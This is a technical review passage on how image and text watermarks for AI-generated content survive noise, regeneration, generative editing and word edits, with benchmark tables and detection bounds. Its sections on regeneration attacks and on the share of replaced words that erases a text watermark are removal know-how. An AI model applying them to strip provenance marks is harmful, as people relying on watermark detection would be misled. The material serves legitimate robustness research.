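Gowal and colleagues report the most detailed detection rates for noise. They compared SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, with seven other watermarks. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, at 512 by 512 pixels, and applied 30 transformations in six groups, including a noise group.

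The researchers set a range of strengths for each transformation by hand, so that human raters would judge that the result kept reasonable quality and the same content. The random setting varied the strength across that range, while the worst setting used the most severe value, usually one end of the range. Even the "worst" noise was therefore within what people considered reasonable, and stronger noise might remove more watermarks.

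For each watermark, the researchers chose a single threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the worst-case transformations. The table gives the share of marked images each detector found at that threshold. "Spatial" covers changes such as rotation and cropping, and "combined" means several transformations together. Some entries have two figures because many images had the same score at the threshold, so no single detection rate corresponds to a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%.

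| Watermark | Payload (bits) | Noise, random | Noise, worst | Spatial, worst | Combined, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.97% | 98% |
| WAM | 32 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 56% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 100% | 100% | 15–16% | 27–28% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 100% | 99.99% | 26% | 21–22% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 99% | 98% | 52% | 31% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 97% | 91–92% | 39% | 28–29% |
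| TrustMark-P | 100 | 95% | 88–89% | 25% | 4–5% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 92–93% | 81–82% | 50% | 7–8% |

The best five systems perform almost equally well under noise. WAM, StegaStamp and TrustMark-Q did slightly better than SynthID-O under the worst noise, but far worse under spatial changes. StegaStamp's detector found the watermark in every noisy image but missed it in about 84% of images with the worst spatial changes. A watermark that passes a noise test can therefore still fail after an edit that takes a few seconds on a phone.

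Under the worst noise, the decoders for TrustMark-P and Video Seal 1.0 read similar shares of their bits correctly, 85% and 86%. But the detection rate was 88–89% for TrustMark-P and 98% for Video Seal 1.0, whose longer payload can tolerate a larger share of errors.

InvisMark's decoder still read 81% of its 100 bits correctly on average. If that accuracy had applied equally to every image, nearly all would have passed, because a 0.1% false positive rate requires only about 66 matching bits, assuming an unwatermarked image has a 50% chance of matching each bit. The errors must have been concentrated in certain images or types of noise.

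The comparison is limited because Google tested its own product. Abud and colleagues did not include SynthID-O among the 32 watermarks they tested, so their study can't be used to check its score. Their study does support the result for WAM, which performed exceptionally well under noise in both studies.

The test conditions also varied between systems. SynthID-O and WAM have a separate detection score, while the other six detectors counted matching payload bits. When Gowal and colleagues counted payload bits for SynthID-O as well, its detection rate was still 99.7% under the worst noise but dropped to 92% under the worst combinations. Image size may have favoured six of its rivals, which work at 256 by 256 pixels, while SynthID-O works at the full 512 by 512. Shrinking the test images to the smaller size could roughly halve independent noise before detection.

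### Whether quality survives depends on the measure

A watermark can resist noise simply because it is strong enough to see. Gowal and colleagues checked for this with the human ratings described earlier. Of the eight systems, StegaStamp added the most visible flaws, and SynthID-O added the fewest, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM. StegaStamp's perfect noise score therefore came with a large loss of image quality. InvisMark made the opposite trade-off, with a faint pattern and the lowest score under noise.

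TrustMark-Q survived the worst noise in 99.99% of cases, but how well it preserves image quality depends on the measure. It is one of the watermarks that scored well on computed measures and poorly with the raters. The paper's text says computed measures tend to agree with people, but one of its figure captions reports little correlation between the two.

The ratings and the noise tests used different kinds of images. The ratings came from AI-generated images of 1536 by 1536 pixels in 25 categories, including sketches and nearly uniform pictures on which a watermark is hard to hide. The noise tests used ordinary photographs at a third of that width. The raters also judged the watermark by itself, so their ratings don't measure how much the added noise spoiled the image.

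Abud and colleagues found similar discrepancies between computed measures. One version of HiDDeN had moderate PSNR and SSIM scores but the lowest score of all the watermarks on CLIP-IQA, a learned measure that rates a picture without comparing it to the original. Measures also differ in how they score damage. Comparing a rotated picture with the original pixel by pixel gives a very poor score, even though the subject looks fine. Noise leaves the pixels in place, so the same comparison reflects its visible damage more accurately. The ranking of noise against rotation at equal quality can therefore depend on the measure.

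### Watermarks hidden in the starting noise

Some in-generation watermarks respond differently to noise. Tree-Ring puts rings into the frequencies of the generator's random starting values. Gaussian Shading, a 2024 scheme, encodes bits in those values while keeping their overall distribution the same as that of ordinary random noise. Neither leaves a fixed pattern of pixel changes for a detector to read.

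Before the detector runs the generator backwards, an encoder converts the picture into a latent representation, a much shorter list of numbers that the model works on. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available image generator, the list has 16,384 numbers. Any noise in the pixels passes through the encoder and every step of the backward run, often about 50, before the detector looks for the watermark.

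Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, argue that this process amplifies small errors. They use Lipschitz constants, which give the largest factor by which an operation can increase the distance between two inputs. For the whole backward run, they show that this factor is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s_T}{1-s_0}}$$

Here s₀ is the share of the picture's signal power that remains at the least noisy end of the model's process, and s<sub>T</sub> is the share at the noisiest end. Since s₀ is close to 1 and s<sub>T</sub> is close to 0, the factor can be large, for example about 32 when s₀ is 0.999. The researchers also argue that most random differences actually grow by about this much, although their argument relies on an idealised model of the denoiser.

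Their main result limits how far the recovered pattern ŵ can end up from the true pattern w:

$$\lVert w-\hat w\rVert\le L_{\text{detect}}\,(1+L_{\text{damage}})\,L_{\text{generate}}\,r$$

The three constants are the stretching factors of the detection process, the damage and the generation process. The last term, r, allows for the error found even in an undamaged picture, because the backward run never recovers the starting values exactly. The bound applies only to damage below a certain size, which also depends on r. The detector recognises the watermark if the distance is at most a threshold R, and requiring a lower false positive rate makes R smaller.

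Yeh and colleagues measured an average distance of 53.7 and a maximum of 60.5 for Tree-Ring in undamaged pictures. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 77.1, so the worst undamaged picture was already at 78% of that limit. Using 90 backward steps instead of 50 reduced the average only to 53.5. RingID, a later variant of Tree-Ring, had a wider margin, with an average of 25.6, a maximum of 45.9 and a threshold of 73.0.

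For added noise, the bound is too loose to guarantee detection for Tree-Ring. Adding the same noise to two pictures doesn't change the distance between them, so the damage constant is 1 and the bracket equals 2. The detection process is meant to undo the generation process, so the product of their constants can't be less than 1. Even with the average value of r, the right-hand side is at least 107, above the threshold of 77.1. This doesn't show that detection fails, because the actual distance may be much smaller than the bound.

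Measurements of other damage suggest that the Tree-Ring watermark often survives added noise. Yeh and colleagues did not test added pixel noise, but they did test JPEG compression, which also scatters small errors across the picture. At a 1% false positive rate, their detector found Tree-Ring in 99.7% of pictures after compression at quality 20 out of 100, and in 93.6% at quality 10. Changes in geometry reduced detection much more, as with post-hoc watermarks. Detection fell to 10.7% after cropping away 10% of the picture, and to 29.3% after rotating the picture by 10 degrees.

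Lee and Chang tested their own watermark directly against pixel noise. It hides a code in the signs of the starting values after a secret transformation. They generated 100 marked images, added Gaussian noise and ran the generator backwards without the original text prompt. They repeated the test with the larger generator SDXL. The table shows how often they recovered a simple watermark and a complete 512-bit message. The PSNR values follow from the noise strengths.

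| Noise (standard deviation) | PSNR | Simple mark, SD 2.1 | Simple mark, SDXL | 512-bit message, SD 2.1 | 512-bit message, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 26 dB | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 20 dB | 96% | 98% | 92% | 94% |

At the strongest setting, the picture is visibly degraded, but the watermark still survives in most cases. With 100 images, a result of 96% could reflect a true rate from about 90% to 99%. Lee and Chang attribute SDXL's slightly better results to its larger latent representation, but differences of two points could easily be chance. They tested their own watermark design, so the figures do not transfer directly to Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading.

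Such a watermark can survive even if the backward run amplifies the noise, because the detector averages over many values. Suppose the errors in the recovered starting values are twice as large as the values. If the errors are random and independent, they reverse about 35% of the signs and leave 65% correct, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that knows all 16,384 expected signs would then score about 38 standard deviations above chance. In practice the errors are partly related, which reduces this margin, but a much smaller margin would still be enough for detection.

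Strengthening the pattern would also leave more room for errors, but it would lower image quality. When Yeh and colleagues roughly doubled the strength of RingID's pattern, the gap between marked and unmarked pictures widened, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rose from 45 to 429. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set, and lower values are better, so the stronger watermark badly damaged the model's output.

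Yeh and colleagues conclude that developers should abandon watermarks in the latent representation and use post-hoc ones. Abud and colleagues recommend in-generation watermarks wherever a provider can use them, because in their tests only these reliably survived regeneration. Tests with only noise don't settle this disagreement, because the best watermarks of both kinds survive noise strong enough to spoil the picture.

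## Why does noise followed by restoration remove more than noise alone?

Random noise alone leaves most of a spread-out watermark in place. A noise-and-restore attack, which researchers usually call regeneration, adds noise and then rebuilds a clean picture with a tool such as a denoiser or a generative model. The result can look good even though the watermark is gone.

A restorer rebuilds a noisy picture using patterns common in ordinary pictures. For example, a speckled blue area was probably smooth sky, and a broken line was probably the edge of a roof. A keyed watermark doesn't follow these patterns, so the restorer can't rebuild it from the rest of the picture.

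Adding noise first causes the denoiser to remove a watermark it might otherwise keep. In a clean picture, a denoiser can treat a watermark with a strength of 0.01 as fine texture and preserve it. After noise of 0.05 is added, variations that small are lost among much larger random ones, and the denoiser smooths away both. Restoration also removes the visible grain, so an attacker can use more noise than viewers would otherwise accept.

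In *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers*, an early version of their study of removable watermarks, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared denoising alone with noise followed by restoration on 100 photographs. A learned denoiser alone left 99.6% of the bits correct in RivaGAN, a neural watermark with a 32-bit payload. When a diffusion model rebuilt the photographs from noisy versions, only 62.9% of the bits were correct, and no complete message survived. An older, more aggressive denoiser, also used without added noise, erased much of two weaker watermarks but left 95% of RivaGAN's bits correct.

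The restored photographs in that test differed in quality, with a PSNR of about 35 dB from the learned denoiser and about 25 dB from the diffusion model. However, PSNR falls whenever a redrawn leaf or brick differs from the original, even if it looks natural.

### Filters, noise and the spectrum of a picture

Su and Girod had already analysed a simpler version of this attack, in which the restorer is a filter that multiplies each frequency in the picture by a fixed factor. Their attacker estimates the watermark from the marked picture with a Wiener filter, which makes the best linear estimate of a hidden signal, then subtracts a multiple of that estimate and adds noise. Against a detector that directly correlates the picture with the watermark, no other combination of filtering and independent noise lowers the average correlation by the same amount with less squared error.

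The attack works because pictures and watermarks can have their power at different frequencies. If S<sub>x</sub> is the picture's power at some frequency and S<sub>w</sub> is the watermark's, the filter that best recovers the picture keeps this share of the signal:

$$\frac{S_x}{S_x+S_w}$$

The filter keeps 99% of the signal where the picture has 100 times the watermark's power, but only 9% where the watermark has ten times the picture's power, which removes most of the watermark and does very little damage to the picture. For some watermarks that are badly matched to the picture, the attack can reduce the average correlation to zero and leave the picture closer to the original than the watermarked version was.

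The remedy is to give the watermark the same spectrum as the picture. Su and Girod call this the power-spectrum condition:

$$S_w=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_x^2}\,S_x$$

Here σ<sub>w</sub>² and σ<sub>x</sub>² are the total power of the watermark and the picture. The filter's factor is then the same at every frequency, so the filter can no longer separate the watermark from the picture. If the watermark has a thousandth of the picture's power, subtracting the best estimate of the watermark removes only about 0.1% of its power. To bring the average correlation to zero by filtering, the attacker would have to subtract the entire picture.

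Matching the watermark's spectrum to the picture's is the best remedy only for the simple correlation detector. A better detector first adjusts for the spectra of the picture and the noise, and against it neither the Wiener attack nor the matched spectrum is optimal. In Su and Girod's numerical experiments, watermarks with equal power at all frequencies did better when the attack caused little distortion, and watermarks with the picture's spectrum did better when it caused a lot.

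A spectrum also describes only part of a picture's structure. A random pattern can have the same spectrum as a photograph but contain no edges, faces or lettering. A generative model has learned what these look like, so it can separate a picture from a watermark that no filter could isolate.

### A limit on every possible detector

The revised version of the study by Zhao and colleagues gives a mathematical limit on what any detector can find after a noise-and-restore attack. In their model, an encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, the attacker adds Gaussian noise to each number, and a restorer turns the noisy list back into a picture. For any detector, the miss rate, or share of marked pictures that it fails to flag, satisfies

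$$\text{miss rate}\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the original picture and the marked one, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their pixel values. L is the factor by which the encoder stretches or shrinks this distance, and it equals 1 if the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels. σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a value.

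At a given false positive rate, the minimum share of marked pictures that a detector misses depends on LΔ/σ, the length of the watermark's trace in the encoded picture divided by the noise level. In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, L is 1 and σ is 1.16Δ, so the ratio is about 0.86. At a false positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Subtracting 0.86 gives about 1.46, and Φ(1.46) is 0.93, so every detector misses at least about 93% of the marked pictures.

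The table shows the highest detection rate that the formula allows for several ratios.

| Watermark trace divided by noise (LΔ/σ) | Highest detection rate at 1% FPR | Highest detection rate at one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.001% |
| 0.86 (worked case) | 7.2% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 60% |

The limit holds for every detector because the proof assumes the easiest case for detection, in which the detector is given both the original and the marked picture and only has to decide which of them the noisy list came from. The possible noisy lists form two clouds whose centres are at most LΔ apart. Noise at right angles to the line between the centres has the same distribution in both clouds, so only the position along that line helps the detector. The detector therefore has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most LΔ/σ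 standard deviations apart, and the formula gives the miss rate of the best possible test.

Restoration can't bring the evidence back, because the restorer works only from the noisy list. If some detector could beat the limit on restored pictures, anyone with the noisy list could run the restorer and then that detector, and the two together would beat the best possible test on the noisy list, which is impossible. Zhao and colleagues take this argument from differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data by adding noise to statistics. Processing a noisy statistic further can't reveal more about a person than the statistic already does.

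The argument requires random noise. Rebuilding a picture by a fixed rule may destroy the watermark in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Why the restored picture can still be good

A second theorem deals with quality. Suppose that a restorer, given the noisy encoding of an unmarked picture, returns a result within some distance of that picture, except with a small probability δ. Given the noisy encoding of the marked version, the same restorer gets within the same distance of the unmarked original, except with a slightly larger probability:

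$$\tilde{\delta}\;\le\;e^{L^2\Delta^2/\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{\delta}$$

This follows from the first theorem. If the restorer failed much more often on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, someone could detect the watermark from its failures. In the worked case, if the restorer fails on 1% of unmarked pictures, this simplified formula shows that it fails on at most 21% of marked ones. The full theorem lowers that limit to 7.2%, which is also the highest detection rate in that case.

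The theorem compares marked pictures with unmarked ones, so it doesn't guarantee that either will look good. More noise strengthens the guarantee of removal but leaves the restorer less of the picture to work from. Unlimited noise would make the output unrelated to the input, while no noise and a perfect restorer would return the marked picture unchanged.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee has little practical value if an attacker adds noise directly to the pixels. The 40 dB watermark in the earlier example picture has a length of 8.9, so the worked case would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 10.3 to every value. That is about ten times the whole range from black to white, and no restorer could recover the picture from it.

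The guarantee is useful only if the encoder shrinks the watermark much more than it shrinks the picture. An encoder that drops the lowest bit of every pixel value completely removes a lowest-bit mark, so L is 0. A filter that keeps only gradual changes in brightness greatly shrinks a watermark made of fine detail. Neural encoders summarise a picture in far fewer numbers, and Zhao and colleagues found that they shrink existing watermarks substantially.

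Their own experiments test whether that was enough. Photographs marked with DWT-DCT-SVD, an older frequency-based scheme, had an average PSNR of 39.4 dB, which for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a distance of about 9.5 between the marked and original versions. The strongest noise in the experiments had a standard deviation of 0.57 in the encoded picture. To guarantee that detectors miss 93% of marked pictures at that noise level, the encoder would have to shrink the distance from 9.5 to 0.49, or about 19-fold.

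An idealised encoder would fall short of that. Suppose it keeps 16,384 of the picture's 786,432 dimensions and treats the watermark as a random pattern. The watermark's length would then shrink by a factor of about 7, to 1.4. At the strongest noise, the theorem's upper limit on detection would still be 53% of the marked pictures.

With 1 as the upper bound for L, as in the worked case, the guarantee would require noise about 19 times the strongest level in the experiments. On these figures, it did not apply to the attacks that Zhao and colleagues ran, and the high removal rates were an empirical result. Those rates are plausible because real detectors fail at much lower noise levels than the guarantee requires. The theorem's ideal detector has access to the original picture. A real detector does not, and it must detect a pattern that the restorer may have distorted in ways the detector's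 designers did not expect. The detector for DWT-DCT-SVD did perform worse than the best the theorem allows.

The theorem has two other gaps. First, Zhao and colleagues have no useful general upper bound on L for neural encoders, because some tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture greatly change such an encoder's output. A designer could build a watermark from such changes to resist attacks that rely on that encoder, but this would not protect it any better against other attacks. Second, the theorem does not strictly cover variational autoencoders, a type of neural compressor that sets its own noise level for each picture, though these compressors removed watermarks very effectively in the experiments.

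### Four older watermarks under the attack

The main experiments used 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures. At a false positive rate of 1%, regeneration removed DWT-DCT-SVD, RivaGAN and a third watermark, SSL, from more than 99% of the pictures. SSL hides its message in the features a pretrained neural network extracts from a picture. For the same loss of quality, regeneration removed more watermarks than added noise, blur or JPEG compression did.

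The fourth watermark, StegaStamp, resisted the compressors, and only a diffusion model with a large amount of noise removed it effectively. But its strong pattern had already noticeably blurred the marked photographs and lowered them to a PSNR of 28.5 dB, compared with 39 to 42 dB for the other watermarks. The change a watermark makes to a photograph is about 3.5 times as large at 28.5 dB as at 39.4 dB. By the theorem, an attacker then needs about 3.5 times as much noise for the same guarantee, which produces a worse picture.

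In the earlier tests, the diffusion model had trouble with human faces and text, where redrawing a small detail can change a person's likeness or a word. The compressors blurred pictures, although they scored better on PSNR and SSIM than the diffusion model.

All four watermarks date from 2021 or earlier, so these results are now mainly historical.

### Post-hoc watermarks in current tests

The WARP benchmark by Abud and colleagues shows that newer designs have not solved the problem. Regeneration lowered the detection rate towards zero for the large majority of the 26 post-hoc watermarks tested, whatever their design.

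Larger pictures do little to protect a watermark from regeneration, which caused an average of 37.1% of payload bits to be misread in the smallest pictures and 30.6% in the largest. Over the same range of sizes, the error rate from programs that smooth out small perturbations fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.8%. Averaging over many pixels reduces the effect of small errors, but it cannot recover a pattern that a generative model has replaced with new content.

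A bit error rate of 37.1% is enough to defeat many detectors. At the benchmark's false positive rate of 0.01%, detecting a 100-bit watermark requires about 69 matching bits, and this error rate leaves about 63. Results for individual watermarks vary around this average.

StegaStamp and Robust-Wide were the most resilient post-hoc schemes across all attacks. Robust-Wide was trained to survive edits by generative models. It was nearly as resilient as the in-generation watermark Gaussian Shading against damage other than regeneration, but not against regeneration itself.

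Adding noise and then restoring the image does not always remove the watermark. One program that works this way, built to clean up images altered to fool image classifiers, was relatively weak against watermarks. This fits the theorem, because a small amount of noise leaves the ratio LΔ/σ high.

The strongest regeneration attacks also produced pictures that looked good. They scored at or near the top on learned measures that rate a picture without using the original, sometimes above the watermarked version. But a measure that compares the pictures before and after the attack showed a large difference. The attack therefore preserves a decorative image much better than a photograph that must be an accurate record.

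### Why some in-generation watermarks survive

Tree-Ring's pattern also affects shapes and layout, so a marked picture and an unmarked one made from the same prompt may both show an astronaut on a horse, but with a different pose and background. The distance Δ between them is then large, and the theorem guarantees little. A restorer that keeps the layout is also likely to keep part of the watermark. Zhao and colleagues still detected Tree-Ring in 99.8% to 100% of pictures after regeneration with a diffusion model, at a 1% false positive rate.

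Abud and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading and the newer MaXsive survived regeneration much better than post-hoc watermarks did. METR, a variant of Tree-Ring, had limited robustness in general. It carries only 10 bits, and the researchers suggest that even one misread bit may matter too much.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, give detection rates at a much stricter limit of one false alarm in a million. They tested PRC and Gaussian Shading++, two watermarks that hide a code in the signs of the generator's starting values. Each row of the table covers 1,000 pictures. The light noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 40 dB.

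| Watermark and type of prompt | Light noise alone | Noise, then restoration | Rebuilt by a neural compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC, photo captions | 99.6% | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| PRC, image-generator prompts | 99.4% | 87.6% | 85.9% |
| Gaussian Shading++, photo captions | 100% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
| Gaussian Shading++, image-generator prompts | 99.8% | 95.0% | 94.3% |

Rebuilding the picture damaged even these watermarks more than light noise did, but most of them survived the rebuilding. Wang and colleagues tested each attack at only one strength, so a heavier rebuild might remove more.

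These results count against Yeh and colleagues' advice to abandon watermarks in the latent representation, at least where regeneration is the main threat.

### Survival under generative editing

People also rebuild pictures without meaning to remove a watermark, for example when they ask an AI editor to replace an object or change the style. *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tests how well eight watermarks survive such edits, all of them read by a detector that runs a generator backwards. The tests covered five editors and five kinds of edit, starting from 100 picture captions, with a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

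After one edit at the main settings, the detector found Tree-Ring in 63% to 80% of pictures, depending on the editor. It found the other seven watermarks in 98.6% to 100%. The test included no watermarks that change pixels directly, so it doesn't show how well those survive.

ZoDiac, one of the seven methods that survived, can mark a finished picture. It looks for starting values that contain the watermark and lead the generator to a close copy of the picture. This suggests that survival depends more on where the pattern is than on whether it is added before or after the picture is made.

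Differences between the watermarks that were not visible after a single edit appeared when the pictures were damaged further. Lee and Cho applied seven treatments separately to each edited picture, including compression, blur and two kinds of neural network reconstruction. Average detection fell to between 36% and 47% for Tree-Ring, and to between 80% and 93% for PRC. ZoDiac stayed between 82% and 91%. Gaussian Shading and three other watermarks remained above 99%.

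Watermarks generally survived best when there was a wide gap between marked and unmarked scores before editing. Lee and Cho measured this gap by dividing the difference between the two average scores by the scores' typical spread. Strengthening the pattern in two watermarks, Tree-Ring and HSTR, widened the gap after editing in every combination tested, but it also changed the source pictures more. They found little evidence that watermarks survive because editors happen to leave the sensitive parts of a picture alone.

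Repeated rebuilding is harder for a watermark to survive than a single round. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) shows that, in an idealised Gaussian model, enough rounds defeat any watermark whose message takes up a fixed share of the picture's capacity, however small. In Lee and Cho's experiment, five successive edits reduced the detection rate for Tree-Ring from 98% to 6%, while five other watermarks stayed at 100%. The evidence for four of those five was still weakening, because the gap between marked and unmarked scores was shrinking.

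## How many changed words does it take to erase a text watermark?

Noise in a text means replaced, inserted or deleted words. The number of changes a watermark survives depends mainly on the length of the text and on how many neighbouring words the detector needs to check each word. In the worked example below, replacing a quarter of the words at random hides a simple watermark in a 200-word passage, while hiding it in an 800-word passage takes replacing nearly half. Few readers would accept either result. Rewriting the text with another language model keeps it readable and often damages the watermark more.

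A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random. Some watermarks change the probabilities, and others change the random draw.

### Favouring a secret set of words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that changes the probabilities of the model's next token. Before each token, a program seeds a random number generator with the previous token and a secret key, then uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The program adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

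A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the green and red groups were equally likely before the bonus, the next token is green 88% of the time with it. But a token that had a 99% probability is still chosen at least 93% of the time, even if it is red. The bonus therefore mainly affects word choice where several words are plausible.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the list for each token and counts the green ones. If G of the T tokens are green and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the z-score is

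$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A threshold of 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In one test of 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green, marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector found 98.4% of them.

### Replacing the source of randomness

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the other design in 2022, while working with OpenAI. It keeps the model's probabilities and replaces only the random draw. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, describe how it works. The key and the preceding tokens give every token w in the vocabulary a number U<sub>w</sub> between 0 and 1 that looks random. If P<sub>w</sub> is the token's probability, the program writes the token with the largest value of

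$$U_w^{\,1/P_w}$$

Suppose "large" has a probability of 60% and the number 0.5, while "big" has a probability of 40% and the number 0.9. The values are 0.31 and 0.77, so the program writes "big". Across many contexts, each word still appears in proportion to its probability.

The detector recomputes the number for each token. These numbers average one half in unmarked text. In marked text, they average two thirds where the model had two equally likely words to choose from, and about 0.91 where it had ten. Where only one word was possible, the average stays at one half, so the token provides no evidence.

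SynthID-Text replaces the draw with a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues developed it at Google and described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Google uses it in the Gemini chatbot, and Claude uses a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The key and the last four tokens produce a seed, which several scoring functions use to give every token a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the program draws eight candidates using the model's probabilities, so the same token can appear more than once. It pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher under the first function, breaking ties at random. The second function reduces the remaining four to two, and the third picks the next token from those two.

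When two different tokens compete, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both tokens do. A token paired with itself scores 1 only half the time. The detector averages the scores over all tokens and functions and checks whether the result is above one half. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 functions, one per round, although each round adds less evidence than the one before. They compared about 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked text.

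### A worked example with 200 words

If each word is one token and half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-word passage would have about 100 green words. If a watermark raises the share to 75%, the passage has 150, and the z-score is 50 divided by √50, or 7.1.

Now suppose someone without the key replaces 30% of the words at random. Each of the detector's tests checks a word against the green list set by the word before it, so a test is unaffected only if both words are unchanged. That happens for 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the tests. Those tests still come out green 75% of the time and the others 50%, so the average number of green words falls to 124.5 and the z-score to 3.5, below the threshold of 4.

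The same damage to an 800-word passage leaves about 498 green words, compared with 400 expected by chance. The z-score is then 6.9, so the detector finds the watermark easily.

In general, if someone replaces a share r of the words and each green list depends on c preceding words, the average z-score is

$$z=(2g-1)\,\sqrt{T}\,(1-r)^{\,c+1}$$

where g is the share of green words before the edits. Every additional preceding word multiplies the score by 1 − r once more. With four preceding words, only 17% of the tests survive when 30% of the words change. The z-score falls to 1.2 for the 200-word passage and 2.4 for the 800-word one. The passage would need about 2,270 words to reach an average score of 4, compared with 267 words when each list depends on one predecessor.

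The table gives the share of words that random replacement must change to bring the average score down to 4.

| Each test depends on | 200 words | 800 words |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 43% | 72% |
| The word and one predecessor | 25% | 47% |
| The word and four predecessors | 11% | 22% |

These percentages don't apply directly to SynthID-Text, which gets several scores from each token. As Desyatirikov (2026) points out in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, outsiders also can't calculate how many edits Claude's watermark tolerates, because Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens the watermark uses.

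The formula assumes that the edits are scattered. Replacing 60 consecutive words in the 200-word passage breaks only about 64 tests, even when each test depends on the four preceding words, and leaves the z-score at 4.8. Insertions and deletions also break the tests whose words they separate. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) proves that, in its own scheme, one edit can break at most as many tests as there are tokens in the window.

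### Why designers use context at all

The watermark would survive more edits if its green list didn't depend on the preceding words. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) uses a single green list for the whole text, and its watermark survived paraphrasing better than the original green-list scheme. However, anyone with enough marked text can discover a fixed list by counting which words appear unusually often. A list that depends on several preceding words is much harder to discover, because each combination of words has its own list.

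Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend using two or three preceding tokens as a compromise. They also describe a rule that covers a longer stretch but uses only one of the earlier tokens, chosen by the key, for each decision. Changing one of h earlier tokens then has only a 1/h chance of breaking the test, so the longer stretch doesn't increase the damage.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, use a watermark that does not depend on the preceding words. Its key is a long sequence of random numbers, and the detector searches for the best alignment between that sequence and the text. With two models not trained to follow instructions, they could detect the watermark from 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of them.

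### Why facts and code carry less signal

The same method did much worse on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's responses had a median length of about 100 tokens, and the detector found the watermark in only about 25% of them. The tokens were more predictable, which left the watermark fewer opportunities to affect them.

Facts and code restrict word choice in the same way. After "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", and most of the symbols in a standard line of code follow from the first few. If half the words in the 200-word example were forced, the watermark would raise the overall share of green words to only 62.5%. The z-score would be 3.5 before anyone changed a word, the same as after replacing 30% of the words in the original example.

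Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure how much choice the model has with a quantity they call spike entropy. For a green list of half the vocabulary and a bonus of 2, it is

$$S=\sum_k\frac{p_k}{1+0.76\,p_k}$$

where p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of each possible token. They prove that the expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 × T × S, using the average value of S. For a completely predictable text, S is 0.57 and the guarantee is half the tokens, the same as chance. Their test passages averaged 0.807, which guarantees about 142 green tokens out of 200, and the actual average was 159.5.

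The passages that their detector missed were mostly predictable. One followed a rigid template of dates and times and scored 2.4, while another repeated a memorised interview and scored −1.1. The detector missed none of the three quarters of passages with the highest spike entropy. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models, and models trained on human feedback, tend to produce more predictable text, so results from small, older models may overstate how many edits a watermark would survive today.

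### Measured damage from edits

*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares five watermarks on passages of about 200 tokens. SynthID here means SynthID-Text, and KGW means the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. EXP and ITS replace the source of randomness. ByteMark, the paper's own scheme, favours words according to the bytes that encode their letters, so one detector can read text from different models. The table gives the AUC, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, for text from one small model, Pythia. An AUC of 1 means the detector separates watermarked text from human text perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

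| Watermark | 15% of words deleted | 15% random tokens inserted | Sentence-by-sentence rewriting | Rewriting by a specialised paraphraser | Rewriting by a general language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 0.9998 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KGW | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ByteMark | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| EXP | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ITS | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

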